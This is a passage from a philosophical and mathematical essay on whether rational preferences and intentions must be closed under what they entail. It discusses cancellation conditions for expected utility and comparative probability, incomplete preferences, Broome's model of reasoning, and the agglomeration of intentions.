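Closing the menus therefore does little to rule out gaps. In one of Bossert and Suzumura's examples, the agent accepts both options from {*x*, *y*} and both from {*x*, *z*}, but only *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. These three menus and {*x*} form a family that is closed under both operations. Suppose the agent accepts an option exactly when it is at least as good as everything on the menu. Then *y* is at least as good as *x*, and since the agent rejects *y* when *z* is added, *y* is not at least as good as *z*. By the same reasoning, *z* is not at least as good as *y*, so the agent has a gap between them.

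### Expected utility from a few comparisons

Avoiding cycles is not enough for expected utility, because a ranking alone leaves out the probabilities that make up each lottery. With finitely many outcomes, a lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. When an agent exchanges one lottery for another, subtracting the old list from the new one gives a list of the changes in each outcome's probability.

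Suppose an agent strictly prefers lottery *P*₁ to *Q*₁, *P*₂ to *Q*₂, and so on up to *Pₙ* and *Qₙ*. Some utility function gives every preferred lottery the higher expected utility if and only if no positive combination of the differences cancels to zero. That is, there are no non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ, at least one of them positive, such that

λ₁(*P*₁ − *Q*₁) + … + λₙ(*Pₙ* − *Qₙ*) = 0.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose that a utility function *u* fits all the preferences. Multiplying each entry in *P*₁ − *Q*₁ by the utility of its outcome and adding the results gives the expected utility of *P*₁ minus that of *Q*₁, which is positive. The same holds for every other pair, so a sum of these expected utility differences with non-negative weights, not all zero, is also positive. If the weighted differences cancelled, that sum would be zero, so they can't cancel.

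The converse has a geometrical proof, which treats each difference as a point in space. If no weighted average of these points is the origin, one average lies closest to it, and the coordinates of that average serve as utilities. They give every difference a positive value, because otherwise a small step from the closest average towards a difference without a positive value would lead to an average even closer to the origin.

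A cycle is a special case of cancellation. If an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, then (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*) = 0. Much as in Suzumura's theorem, a combination that cancels may include weak preferences, but it is a problem only if it gives some strict preference a positive weight.

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described the most famous case of cancellation without a cycle. In a common version, people choose between lotteries A and B and then between C and D.

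| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A − B | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| D − C | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.10 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich, and D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D has the larger prize. These two preferences involve four different lotteries, so they can't form a cycle. But no utility function fits both, because preferring A to B requires 0.11*u*($1m) to be greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0), and preferring D to C requires it to be smaller.

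The conflict does not depend on any closure assumption, since the agent need not rank any other lotteries or hold any preferences besides these two. The agent could even rank all four lotteries, in the order A, B, D, C, and satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence on that domain. Independence never applies there, because none of the four is a mixture of two others.

Independence would constrain these preferences if the domain included all mixtures of the options. An even chance of A or D is the same lottery as an even chance of B or C: both give nothing with probability 0.45, $1 million with probability 0.5 and $5 million with probability 0.05. If the agent satisfied independence and transitivity on that larger domain, it would therefore have to prefer this lottery to itself. On a small domain, the cancellation condition rules out such preferences, as independence does on a closed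 domain.

The theorem depends on the number of comparisons being finite. Suppose an agent prefers a modest prize to nothing, but prefers any chance of a great prize, however small, to the modest prize for certain. No finite selection of these preferences cancels, but no utility function fits them all, because the expected utility of the gamble approaches that of nothing as the chance shrinks. Infinite cases therefore need a further condition, such as continuity. *Weak Comparative Probability on Infinite Sets* (Fishburn, 1975), which deals with rankings of events by probability, similarly combines a cancellation condition with one that excludes infinitely large differences of this kind.

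### A closed domain that is still too small

A complete ranking of events over a closed domain can lack any numerical representation. Suppose an agent ranks events by how probable it considers them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed an additivity condition: if event *C* shares no states with *A* or *B*, then *A* is at least as probable as *B* exactly when "*A* or *C*" is at least as probable as "*B* or *C*". He conjectured that a ranking of finitely many events always fits some probability function if it is complete and transitive, satisfies this condition, ranks no event below the impossible one, and ranks the certain event above the impossible one.

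Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an example on five states, which *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) presents in a later formulation. Write 13 for the event that state 1 or state 3 is actual. The example has four comparisons:

- 4 is less probable than 13;
- 23 is less probable than 14;
- 15 is less probable than 34;
- 134 is less probable than 25.

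States 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice among the less probable events and twice among the more probable ones. States 2 and 5 each occur once on each side. The four less probable events therefore have the same total probability as the four more probable ones under any probability function. If all four comparisons held, the totals would differ, so no probability function satisfies all four.

A ranking of all 32 events can contain these four comparisons and still satisfy de Finetti's conditions. To construct one, we give states 1 to 5 the weights 11, 20, 51, 61 and 100, and rank events by total weight. The first three comparisons hold, with weights of 61 against 62, 71 against 72, and 111 against 112. The fourth fails, because {1, 3, 4} weighs 123 and {2, 5} weighs 120. No event weighs 121 or 122, so these two events are adjacent in the ranking, and swapping them makes the fourth comparison hold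 without changing any other. The swap also preserves additivity, because the two events share no states and together include all five, so there is no state to add to both or remove from both. The new ranking therefore satisfies all of de Finetti's conditions.

The events in this example form a Boolean algebra, so the domain is closed under negation, conjunction and disjunction. Turning comparisons into gambles, as Slinko (2007) does in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, helps show what is missing. An agent that considers *B* more probable than *A* should want a gamble that pays 1 if *B* occurs without *A*, costs 1 if *A* occurs without *B*, and otherwise pays nothing.

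| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 23 below 14 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 below 34 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 134 below 25 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this form, additivity means that if an agent wants two gambles, it also wants their sum, provided the sum's only payoffs are −1, 0 and 1. In the example, the sum of any two of the gambles has a payoff of 2 or −2 in some state, so the rule never applies to them. The first two add up to a gamble that pays 2 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2. Wanting it would mean considering state 1 more than half as probable as state 2. The last two add up to the opposite gamble, which loses 2 in state 1 and pays 1 in state 2. Wanting both sums is contradictory, but no comparison between two events on the five states can express either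 one.

The conflict among the four comparisons appears when the agent ranks more events. Suppose the agent also ranks events that combine the states with a coin toss, and considers heads and tails equally probable in each state. It must then rank state 1 above, below or level with "state 2 and heads". By additivity, the first two comparisons imply that state 1 is more probable than "state 2 and heads", and the other two imply that it is less probable, so the agent can no longer hold all four. Savage's axiom P6 lets the states be divided without end, which makes such comparisons available in every case. This is why he could derive probabilities from simple axioms.

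If the domain stays finite, the axiom has to be stronger instead. Dana Scott gave the standard version in 1964. It applies to two equally long lists of events, *A*₁, …, *Aₙ* and *B*₁, …, *Bₙ*, such that every state belongs to as many events on one list as on the other. If the agent considers each of *A*₁, …, *Aₙ*₋₁ at least as probable as its counterpart, it must consider *Bₙ* at least as probable as *Aₙ*. De Finetti's conjecture becomes a theorem when this cancellation condition replaces additivity. Scott proved it with a hyperplane-separation argument, as *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) recounts. The proof of the theorem about lotteries uses the same kind of geometry.

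Scott's condition is less intuitive as a requirement on an agent because it is so strong. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes it as infinitely many axioms, one for each length of list. According to Slinko, no finite number of these axioms suffices for all finite sets of states, but finitely many suffice for any given number of states. With *n* states, checking combinations of at most *n* + 1 different comparisons is enough.

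Incomplete rankings need an even stronger condition. Suppose the agent's comparisons imply that twice the probability of *A* is at least twice the probability of *B*. If its ranking is complete, Scott's condition forces it to consider *A* at least as probable as *B*, because ranking *B* higher and using that comparison twice would violate the condition. If the agent doesn't rank *A* against *B*, Scott's condition may allow this, even though every probability function that fits the agent's comparisons makes *A* at least as probable as *B*. Ríos Insua, and later Alon and Lehrer, introduced a generalised axiom for incomplete rankings. *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability* proves that this axiom is stronger than Scott's, given their other axioms.

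### Testing choices against other axioms

Economists often want to know whether choices fit a ranking with a particular structure, not necessarily expected utility. Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, study axioms that require preferences to stay the same when an operation changes both options in the same way. For example, independence requires that mixing both options with the same lottery does not change which one the agent prefers, and stationarity requires the same when two rewards are delayed equally.

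In one example, a consumer can receive a pair of socks or a bottle of wine after some number of days. The consumer prefers wine today to socks today, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. These preferences contain no cycle, so some complete and transitive ranking fits them. But under stationarity, a consumer who prefers wine today to socks today must also prefer wine to socks when both arrive on the same later day. This creates a cycle: the consumer must prefer wine tomorrow to socks tomorrow, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, wine in two days to socks in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow.

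Caradonna and Chambers prove that looking for such indirect cycles is a complete test when the order of the operations doesn't matter. Delays have this property, since a delay of one day followed by two is the same as two followed by one. The result also covers comparisons of probability, if events are treated as lists of whole numbers and the operation adds the same list to both sides. The five-state example then becomes an ordinary cycle, which the limited domain of events had hidden.

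When order matters, an agent's preferences can be free of indirect cycles and still have no suitable extension. For example, let *x* and *y* be two endless sequences of meals, and write *ax* for having meal *a* first and then *x*. Stationarity requires that adding the same meal to the start of two sequences preserves the preference between them. Suppose the agent prefers *ax* to *by*, *bx* to *ay*, *cy* to *dx* and *dy* to *cx*, but does not rank *x* against *y*.

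- If *y* is at least as good as *x*, then *by* is at least as good as *bx*, and *ay* as *ax*. This gives the cycle *ax* ≻ *by* ≽ *bx* ≻ *ay* ≽ *ax*.
- If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then *dx* is at least as good as *dy*, and *cx* as *cy*. This gives the cycle *cy* ≻ *dx* ≽ *dy* ≻ *cx* ≽ *cy*.

The agent's preferences cause no trouble as long as it leaves *x* and *y* unranked, but any complete ranking has to rank them. Caradonna and Chambers use methods from automated theorem proving to give a general test for such cases, but concede that it may be hard to apply in practice.

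Expected utility does not have this problem. The result of mixing with one lottery and then another depends on the order, but we can restate independence in terms of differences between lotteries, which can be added in any order. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that if incomplete preferences over lotteries satisfy the other expected utility axioms, they can always be extended to rank every lottery while still satisfying those axioms.

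### Sets of utility functions

Incomplete preferences can usually be completed in many ways, and choosing one would attribute preferences to the agent that it does not have. Aumann, and later Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, therefore represented incomplete preferences over lotteries by a set of utility functions. The agent considers *X* at least as good as *Y* if and only if every function in the set gives *X* at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give *X* a higher expected utility and others give *Y* a higher one, the agent does not rank the two.

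The holidays from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem illustrate this, with Amsterdam again at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Suppose the agent is no longer indifferent between Bangkok and a ¾ chance of Cardiff. It now judges only that Bangkok is at least as good as a 0.5 chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam), and that a 0.8 chance of Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok. Any utility for Bangkok from 0.5 to 0.8 fits these judgments. An even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff then has an expected utility from 0.75 to 0.9. This is higher than the expected utility of a 0.7 chance of Cardiff under all the fitting utility functions, but higher than that of a 0.85 chance under only some of them.

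Utility functions therefore still exist when an agent has few preferences, but choosing a zero and a unit no longer makes them unique. With three or more outcomes, finitely many strict preferences never fix the utilities, because a utility function that satisfies finitely many strict inequalities still satisfies them after a small enough change to any one of its values. Fixing an exact value requires an indifference, as in the original example, or an infinite series of preferences that narrows the possible values to one.

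More is lost when the agent's probabilities are also indefinite. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a theory in which lotteries can depend on the state of the world. Some of the functions that fit the agent's preferences may then not separate into a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Suppose two functions that do separate both fit. In the first, rain has a probability of 0.2 and a picnic has a utility of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. In the second, both numbers are 0.8. Their average also agrees with every preference they share. It gives rain a probability of 0.5, but values the picnic at 0.68 in rain (0.34 ÷ 0.5) and 0.32 when it is dry (0.16 ÷ 0.5). Nau proves that with the usual axiom of state-independence, at least one function separates. He needs a stronger axiom to represent the preferences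 using only functions that separate.

These representations give up completeness but keep closure. Nau's agent has preferences over all lotteries, and they include everything that transitivity, independence and continuity entail. Nau describes such an agent briefly by giving a basis, a collection of preferences from which one can deduce all the others using the axioms. In the holiday example, the two judgments about Bangkok and the preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam form a basis. The preference for an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff over a 0.7 chance of Cardiff follows from them by independence and transitivity.

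Geometrically, each difference between lotteries in the basis is a direction that the agent considers an improvement. Positive combinations of improvements are also improvements, and together they form a cone. The agent weakly prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when *X* − *Y* lies in the cone. Each utility function in the set assigns a value of at least zero to every direction in the cone, so a larger basis means a larger cone and a smaller set of utility functions. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) builds a similar cone from the gambles that an agent accepts, and compares taking positive combinations of those gambles to deductive closure in logic.

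An agent could hold only the three preferences in the basis and never form the ones that follow from them. The utility functions would then represent the closure of its preferences instead of the preferences it holds, as with the agent that had no view on *a* and *c*.

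## Must a rational agent hold every preference that its other preferences entail?

An agent that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but has no view on *a* and *c*, lacks a preference that transitivity entails. Whether this makes it irrational depends on what transitivity demands. There are three candidate norms:

- Attitude closure requires an agent to hold every preference that its other preferences entail, so this agent must prefer *a* to *c*.
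- Consistency requires only that the agent's preferences do not conflict under the axioms. The agent must not prefer *c* to *a* or be indifferent between them, but it may have no view.
- Extendability requires that some complete set of preferences satisfying the axioms include the ones the agent holds. This agent passes.

When transitivity is the only axiom at issue, preferences are consistent exactly when they are extendable, because preferences without strict cycles always have a complete and transitive extension. Under other axioms, preferences can be consistent without being extendable. For example, the earlier agent with four preferences over sequences of meals had no conflict as long as it left *x* and *y* unranked, but no complete ranking that satisfied stationarity could include its preferences.

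| Preferences held | Closed? | Consistent? | Extendable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≻ *b* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *c* ≻ *a* | No | No | No |
| The four preferences over meals, with all that transitivity and stationarity add | Yes | Yes | No |

### Three conditions on attitudes of any kind

Dietrich and colleagues, whose definition of closure covers attitudes of any kind, define consistency and completeness just as generally. Under a given theory of rationality, a constitution (an agent's total set of attitudes) is

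- consistent if some rational constitution contains all of its attitudes;
- complete if it contains all the attitudes of some rational constitution.

A consistent agent could therefore become rational just by adding attitudes, and a complete agent just by dropping them. Suppose someone intends to catch a train and believes this requires leaving now, but does not intend to leave. If rationality requires people to intend the means they believe necessary, this person is irrational but may be consistent, since adding the intention would fix the problem. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to tea is irrational but may be complete, since dropping one preference would fix the problem. An agent with every possible attitude would be closed but inconsistent.

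Consistency, completeness and closedness apply to a whole constitution, while familiar requirements such as transitivity apply to a few attitudes at a time. A theorem connects the two. Here, a condition is a requirement of a theory if every constitution that is rational under the theory satisfies it. If there is at least one such constitution, then a constitution is consistent if and only if it satisfies all the theory's consistency requirements, such as the ban on preference cycles. Likewise, it is complete if and only if it satisfies all the completeness requirements, and closed if and only if it satisfies all the closedness requirements, such as transitivity.

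The proof for consistency shows how the theorem works. Suppose a constitution *C* satisfies all the consistency requirements, each of which forbids having all the attitudes in some set. The condition "do not have all the attitudes in *C*" has the same form, but *C* violates this condition, so it can't be one of the theory's requirements. Some rational constitution must therefore violate it too, by containing everything in *C*. Conversely, a constitution that contains a forbidden set has no rational extension.

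Anyone who counts transitivity as a requirement of rationality, in the form "if you prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, you prefer *a* to *c*", has therefore already accepted closure for those preferences. The definitions can't show that this form is correct. If a more lenient theory counts an agent with only the first two preferences as rational, then under that theory the two don't entail the third, and the agent is still closed. So the dispute is about which constitutions are rational, and it needs arguments from outside the formal framework.

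### What reasoning can achieve

One such argument would be that people cannot make their attitudes closed. Dietrich and colleagues address this by formalising the work of John Broome. Broome's *Précis* (2015) of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning* distinguishes rationality, which requires certain relations among a person's attitudes, from reasoning, the process of forming a new attitude from existing ones. A person reasons by operating on the contents of these attitudes, following a rule. Broome complains that other writers on rationality only describe its requirements, as if it were obvious that people could satisfy them by reasoning.

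Broome discussed reasoning with preferences in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006). A hiker might think, "Rather the coast than the forest, and rather the forest than the city. So, rather the coast than the city." The word "rather" marks a preference, just as "shall" marks an intention in "Doctors recommend resting, so I shall rest". The hiker is thinking about the coast and the city, whereas someone who thinks "I prefer the coast to the forest and the forest to the city, so I prefer the coast to the city" is reasoning about their preferences and ends up with a belief about them, which may be false.

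Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) introduced the formal version in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*. In this version, a reasoning rule consists of a set of premise attitudes and one conclusion attitude. Whenever a person has all the premises, the rule adds the conclusion. The person applies rules until none adds anything new.

Reasoning of this kind can make any constitution closed if it has one rule for each requirement, with the same structure as that requirement. For transitivity, the rule leads from *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c* to *a* ≻ *c*. This reasoning also preserves consistency, because it adds only attitudes that every rational extension of the constitution already contains.

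Reasoning can't achieve consistency, because it never removes an attitude. Someone with a preference cycle still has the cycle after adding any number of other preferences. Broome thinks consistency is usually achieved by automatic processes, such as losing a belief when one notices a conflict.

Apart from trivial cases, a person can achieve completeness only by giving up consistency. They could follow the rule "always prefer *x* to *y*", which has no premises. But if they already prefer *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, the rule creates a cycle. A more careful rule would apply only where the person lacked a preference, but on Broome's account reasoning can't start from the absence of an attitude.

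The negative results depend on this narrow notion of reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Drucker's objection that someone who reasons to the conclusion that it is not raining has also used reasoning to drop the belief that it is raining. They also note that reasoning can achieve completeness if its rules may let the reasoner choose among several conclusions.

The positive result shows that a person can reach closure through reasoning, at least when finitely many rules are enough. With infinitely many rules, the person might never finish, and Dietrich and colleagues call their own treatment of that case a questionable idealisation. But the result does not show that rationality requires closure. For Broome, reasoning is correct when rationality permits a person to base the new attitude on the old ones, and a person need not carry out reasoning that is only permitted.

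### Commitment

A simple argument for closure has two premises:

1. Someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* has a commitment to preferring *a* to *c*.
2. A rational agent holds every preference to which it has a commitment.

The second premise is doubtful, because being committed to a preference differs from having it. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all the theorems, most of which nobody has ever thought of. Being committed to preferring *a* to *c* may only mean that the agent must not hold a contrary preference and that, if it compares *a* and *c* while keeping its other preferences, it should prefer *a*. The agent can meet both requirements before it has formed the preference.

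An agent that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* can satisfy transitivity by dropping one of these preferences instead of adding a preference for *a* over *c*. Suppose it compares *a* with *c* and finds *c* clearly more attractive. It may then decide that it was wrong to prefer *a* to *b*. Broome takes rationality to require the whole conditional, "if you have the first two preferences, you have the third", which the agent can satisfy either way.

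The philosopher Adrian Piper rejects the distinction between the commitment and the preference. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* treats transitivity as a conceptual implication, so a person who ranks *F* over *G* and *G* over *H* thereby ranks *F* over *H*. *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, a chapter of the second volume, rewrites preference with the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not". Piper objects that the standard notation treats "≻" much like "=" or ">" in mathematics, although preference is someone's attitude towards a pair of options. According to Piper, this is why orthodox decision theory can't express what is inconsistent about a preference cycle.

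In the new notation, preferring *x* to *y* becomes P(*x* and not *y*), where P stands for the person's preference. Indifference becomes P(*x* or *y*), which Piper calls "Epicurean" because the person is happy with either option. The "Stoic" alternative, on which indifference means preferring neither, would not distinguish indifference from a gap. The usual rules of logic apply inside the brackets, so "*x* or *y*, but not both, and not *y*" reduces to "*x* and not *y*".

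The rules do not apply across two separate preferences. If a person prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, merging the contents gives "*a* and not *b*, and *b* and not *c*", which is a contradiction, even though the preferences are reasonable. Piper therefore adopts a "No-Trespass Rule" that keeps the two sets of brackets apart. The connectives alone then can't produce P(*a* and not *c*), so transitivity has to be added as a further principle. Piper attributes violations of transitivity to a failure to keep all three alternatives in mind, which is also a failure to meet the conditions for being a conscious and intentional chooser. This makes genuine preferences closed by definition. But if someone has made two of the comparisons and not yet the third, "preference" still seems the natural word for what they have.

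### Guidance in new choices

Closure might matter because agents meet menus they have not seen before. The argument runs:

1. If an agent's preferences bear on a new menu, they should guide its choice.
2. The preferences for *a* over *b* and for *b* over *c* bear on the menu {*a*, *c*}.
3. Only a preference between *a* and *c* can guide a choice from that menu.

So the agent should prefer *a* to *c*. The model in Dietrich and colleagues gives the third premise some support. Its principle linking preference to choice applies to someone who believes that certain options are available, ranks some of them above all the rest, and is indifferent among those at the top. Such a person must intend one of the top options. If someone has no preference between *a* and *c*, the principle doesn't apply to {*a*, *c*}, so they can intend to take *c* without violating it.

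The argument shows that the agent needs the preference by the time it chooses. If the agent can derive the preference when the menu appears, the argument gives it no reason to have formed the preference earlier.

Suppose an agent has ranked ten options by comparing each with the next one down. Its nine comparisons entail a preference in all 45 pairs, 36 of which it may never have considered. To choose between the first and tenth options, it can derive its preference by applying transitivity eight times. With 1,000 options, 999 comparisons entail 499,500 preferences, so storing the comparisons and deriving the rest on demand saves much memory. Dietrich and colleagues point out a similar trade-off for rules. A single rule with all nine comparisons as premises would give the preference between the first and tenth options in one step, but an agent with a special rule for every such case has many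 more rules to store.

Whether this agent has nine preferences or 45 depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the agent has all 45, as long as it reliably derives the answer when asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that explains such dispositions. On that view, the agent has nine preferences, and its other 36 dispositions come from these nine and its ability to reason. To satisfy closure, an agent needs little more than competence on the first view, but on the second it must hold many judgments that it could do without.

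### Limited minds and trivial attitudes

If preferences are judgments, Wedgwood's doubt that a finite mind could have infinitely many of them also applies to closure. If someone prefers tea to coffee, independence entails that they prefer a 30 percent chance of tea to a 30 percent chance of coffee (with nothing otherwise), and likewise for every other probability above zero, so one preference entails infinitely many. If rationality can require only what an agent is able to do, it doesn't require closure over lotteries.

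A defender of closure could treat it as an ideal and deny that rationality requires only what is possible. But this weakens the norm, since falling short of an unattainable ideal is not grounds for criticism. It also fits poorly with how choice theorists use their axioms. Dietrich and colleagues observe that those who interpret the axioms as norms seem to assume that people can satisfy them, presumably by reasoning.

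Modus ponens, the requirement to believe *q* if one believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*", has the same form as transitivity. If rationality requires closure of belief, it would be odd if it did not also require closure of preference. But the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. Anyone who believes that it is raining could infer endless further claims, such as that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, but there is no point in doing so. Harman also distinguished implication, which holds between propositions, from inference, which changes what a person believes, so the fact that one proposition implies another does not by itself require anyone to believe the second.

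The same applies to preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone choosing among five objects, *A* to *E*, to show that people often neither have nor need complete preferences. If this person prefers *A* to each of the others, that is enough to determine what they should choose. Suppose they also prefer *B* to *C* and *C* to *D*. Closure then requires them to prefer *B* to *D*, but this preference makes no difference to what they should choose.

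Broome's own requirements on belief are more modest. He thinks rationality requires people to believe what obviously follows from something they believe, and his version of modus ponens applies only to someone who cares whether *q* is true. If the analogy with belief supports anything, it supports an equally restricted norm for preference: an agent that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and cares how *a* compares with *c*, should prefer *a* to *c*. This norm accommodates both the commitment and the need for guidance. An agent that leaves 36 of its 45 preferences underived until they matter does not violate it.

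### Failing to see an implication

An agent may care about a comparison and still not see what its other attitudes imply. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, model such agents through their bets. A bet pays a fixed prize if at least one statement on a list is true. The agent perceives that one statement implies another if it sees no value in adding the first to any list that already contains the second. For instance, someone who would win if it rains gains nothing from also winning if it rains heavily, so anyone who would pay to add heavy rain to the list has missed the implication.

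The main example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1983 described Linda to subjects as an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Eighty-five percent thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Presumably they would also pay to add the first statement to a bet on the second.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, under weak conditions, the implications an agent perceives determine a set of states and, for each statement, the states where the agent takes it to be true. This makes it possible to test explanations of the mistake. The subjects may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", or they may have read "and" as "or". Adding "bank teller" to a bet on "bank teller and feminist" is worth something on the first reading but nothing on the second.

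Suppose an agent has the first misreading and then realises that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It now counts "bank teller" as true in a state where it previously counted it as false. It hasn't learned a fact about Linda, because it has ruled out no state. It has improved by thought alone, like an agent that derives a tenth comparison from the nine it already has.

Before the agent makes this correction, it may fail to prefer an option that is better in every case. Suppose act *f* pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she is not. Act *g* pays 3 if she is a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist, and 1 if she is not a bank teller. Someone who sees the implication knows that *f* always pays 1 more. But the misreading allows a state in which "bank teller and feminist" and "not a bank teller" are both true. In that state *f* pays 2, while *g* is described as paying both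 3 and 1. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model a cautious agent that prefers *f* only if its expected payoff is higher on every way of resolving such ambiguities. If *g* pays 3 in the contradictory state, it pays 1 more than *f* there and 1 less everywhere else, so an agent that considers this state at least 50 percent likely will not prefer *f*.

An agent may hold every preference that it thinks its other preferences entail and still lack one that the modeller thinks they entail. A norm of closure must therefore specify whose view of entailment counts. Requiring agents to draw the implications they see is reasonable but lenient, while requiring them to draw every implication demands that they make no logical mistakes.

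The demand that an agent see what its preferences entail is a problem for the other norms too, including consistency. An agent can hold inconsistent preferences because it has missed an implication, as many people do in Allais's example, where seeing the conflict takes some arithmetic. So failures of insight are no reason to favour consistency over closure. The objections from limited minds and trivial attitudes do favour consistency, because an agent can avoid conflict by having few preferences, whereas closure requires it to form more.

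### Extendability as the norm

Many decision theorists take a position that avoids both completeness and closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Richard Jeffrey, who in 1983 proposed that rational preferences must be coherently extendible. James Joyce later defended a similar requirement in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. The argument has three steps:

1. Rationality makes demands on the judgments an agent has, but does not tell it to have a judgment in the first place.
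2. If an agent's preferences are not extendable, it can't settle every comparison without violating an axiom or giving up a preference it already has.
3. Judgments that exclude every rational way of settling the remaining comparisons are themselves at fault.

The first step is a common reason for rejecting completeness, but it also rules out closure, which requires an agent to have a further judgment when it has certain others. Someone who wants closure without completeness must instead say that rationality requires a judgment only when the agent has certain other judgments.

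Mark Kaplan defends a position of this kind in *In defense of modest probabilism* (2010). He opposes the orthodox demand for a precise degree of confidence in every hypothesis, because the evidence often does not warrant such precision. Kaplan's agent has several value assignments, like the agents that Aumann represented by sets of utility functions. It can lack a preference where the assignments disagree, but it must have every preference on which they all agree. Extendability alone would require only that at least one complete assignment fit the agent's existing preferences.

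Extendability is therefore a weak norm. An agent with no preferences satisfies it. So does an agent that compares *a* with *c*, sees that its other preferences favour *a*, and still declines to form a preference between them. The second agent seems to have made a mistake, and a norm restricted to comparisons the agent cares about would explain why.

In other cases extendability may be too strong. The agent with four preferences over meals violates it because those preferences conflict with ranking *x* above *y*, below *y* or level with it. If the agent simply hasn't made up its mind, this is a fair criticism, because whatever it decides, it will have to give up at least one of the four. But *x* and *y* may be so different that neither is better and they are not equally good. The agent then never has to rank them, and it is unclear why a conflict that arises only from a ranking it rightly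 avoids should count against the preferences it has. The third step of the argument is plausible only if every comparison has an answer that the agent could rightly accept.

Permanent gaps also raise doubts about what preferences entail. Suppose someone has a gap between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either would not make them prefer it. A coin toss has put the egg in one of two closed boxes and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Every complete extension that satisfies the expected utility axioms and values the dollar ranks the left box higher, because it offers the same chances and a dollar more. Closure therefore requires the person to prefer the left box. Yet they know that if they could see inside the boxes, they would have no preference between them, however the coin landed. Extendability allows them to have no preference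 before looking, too. Caspar Hare drew attention to cases of this form in 2010.

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents another puzzle about choice under uncertainty for people whose preferences are incomplete because they value things in several dimensions. His example is Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. Lederman develops a new theory of choice for such people, but also asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences. If it does, rationality also requires closure, because complete preferences that satisfy the axioms already include every preference they entail.

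## Are decisions closed under conjunction and consequence?

Someone with a permanent gap between two options may still have to choose one of them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) supposes that the young man cannot compare the values at stake. The young man can still decide to stay without coming to prefer staying. Since people can decide without preferring, closure principles for decisions and for preferences need separate arguments.

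### How a decision differs from a preference

A decision settles what the agent will do, whereas a preference only compares two options. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several options they find equally attractive. The plan then guides their later conduct in a way that the desires behind it did not.

A decision also ends deliberation. According to *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (Rozeboom 2015), people who are still deliberating hold back from each option because they are not yet willing to accept its drawbacks, and deciding means becoming willing to accept them. People can have preferences before, during and after deliberation, including preferences about options that nobody has offered.

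Finally, a decision picks one of several mutually exclusive options, whereas a ranking includes them all. In Bratman's example, someone may want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is no time for both. Having both desires is not irrational, but intending to do both things would be.

Deciding to do something normally produces an intention to do it, so philosophers mostly discuss closure in terms of intentions.

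### Conjunction

Agglomeration is the principle that someone who intends *A* and intends *B* should intend *A* and *B* together. Bratman defends it by arguing that people form intentions in advance largely to coordinate their activities, and that intentions can do this only if they fit together into one plan that the person could carry out if their beliefs are true. So if it is rational to intend *A* and rational to intend *B*, it should not be irrational to intend both together.

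This argument shows that it must be possible to combine an agent's intentions, which is a consistency condition. Full agglomeration is a closure condition, because it also requires the agent to have the combined intention. Someone who intends to shop at noon and meet a friend at one may coordinate the two well without forming a third intention to do both. Intentions, like preferences, can therefore be consistent without being closed.

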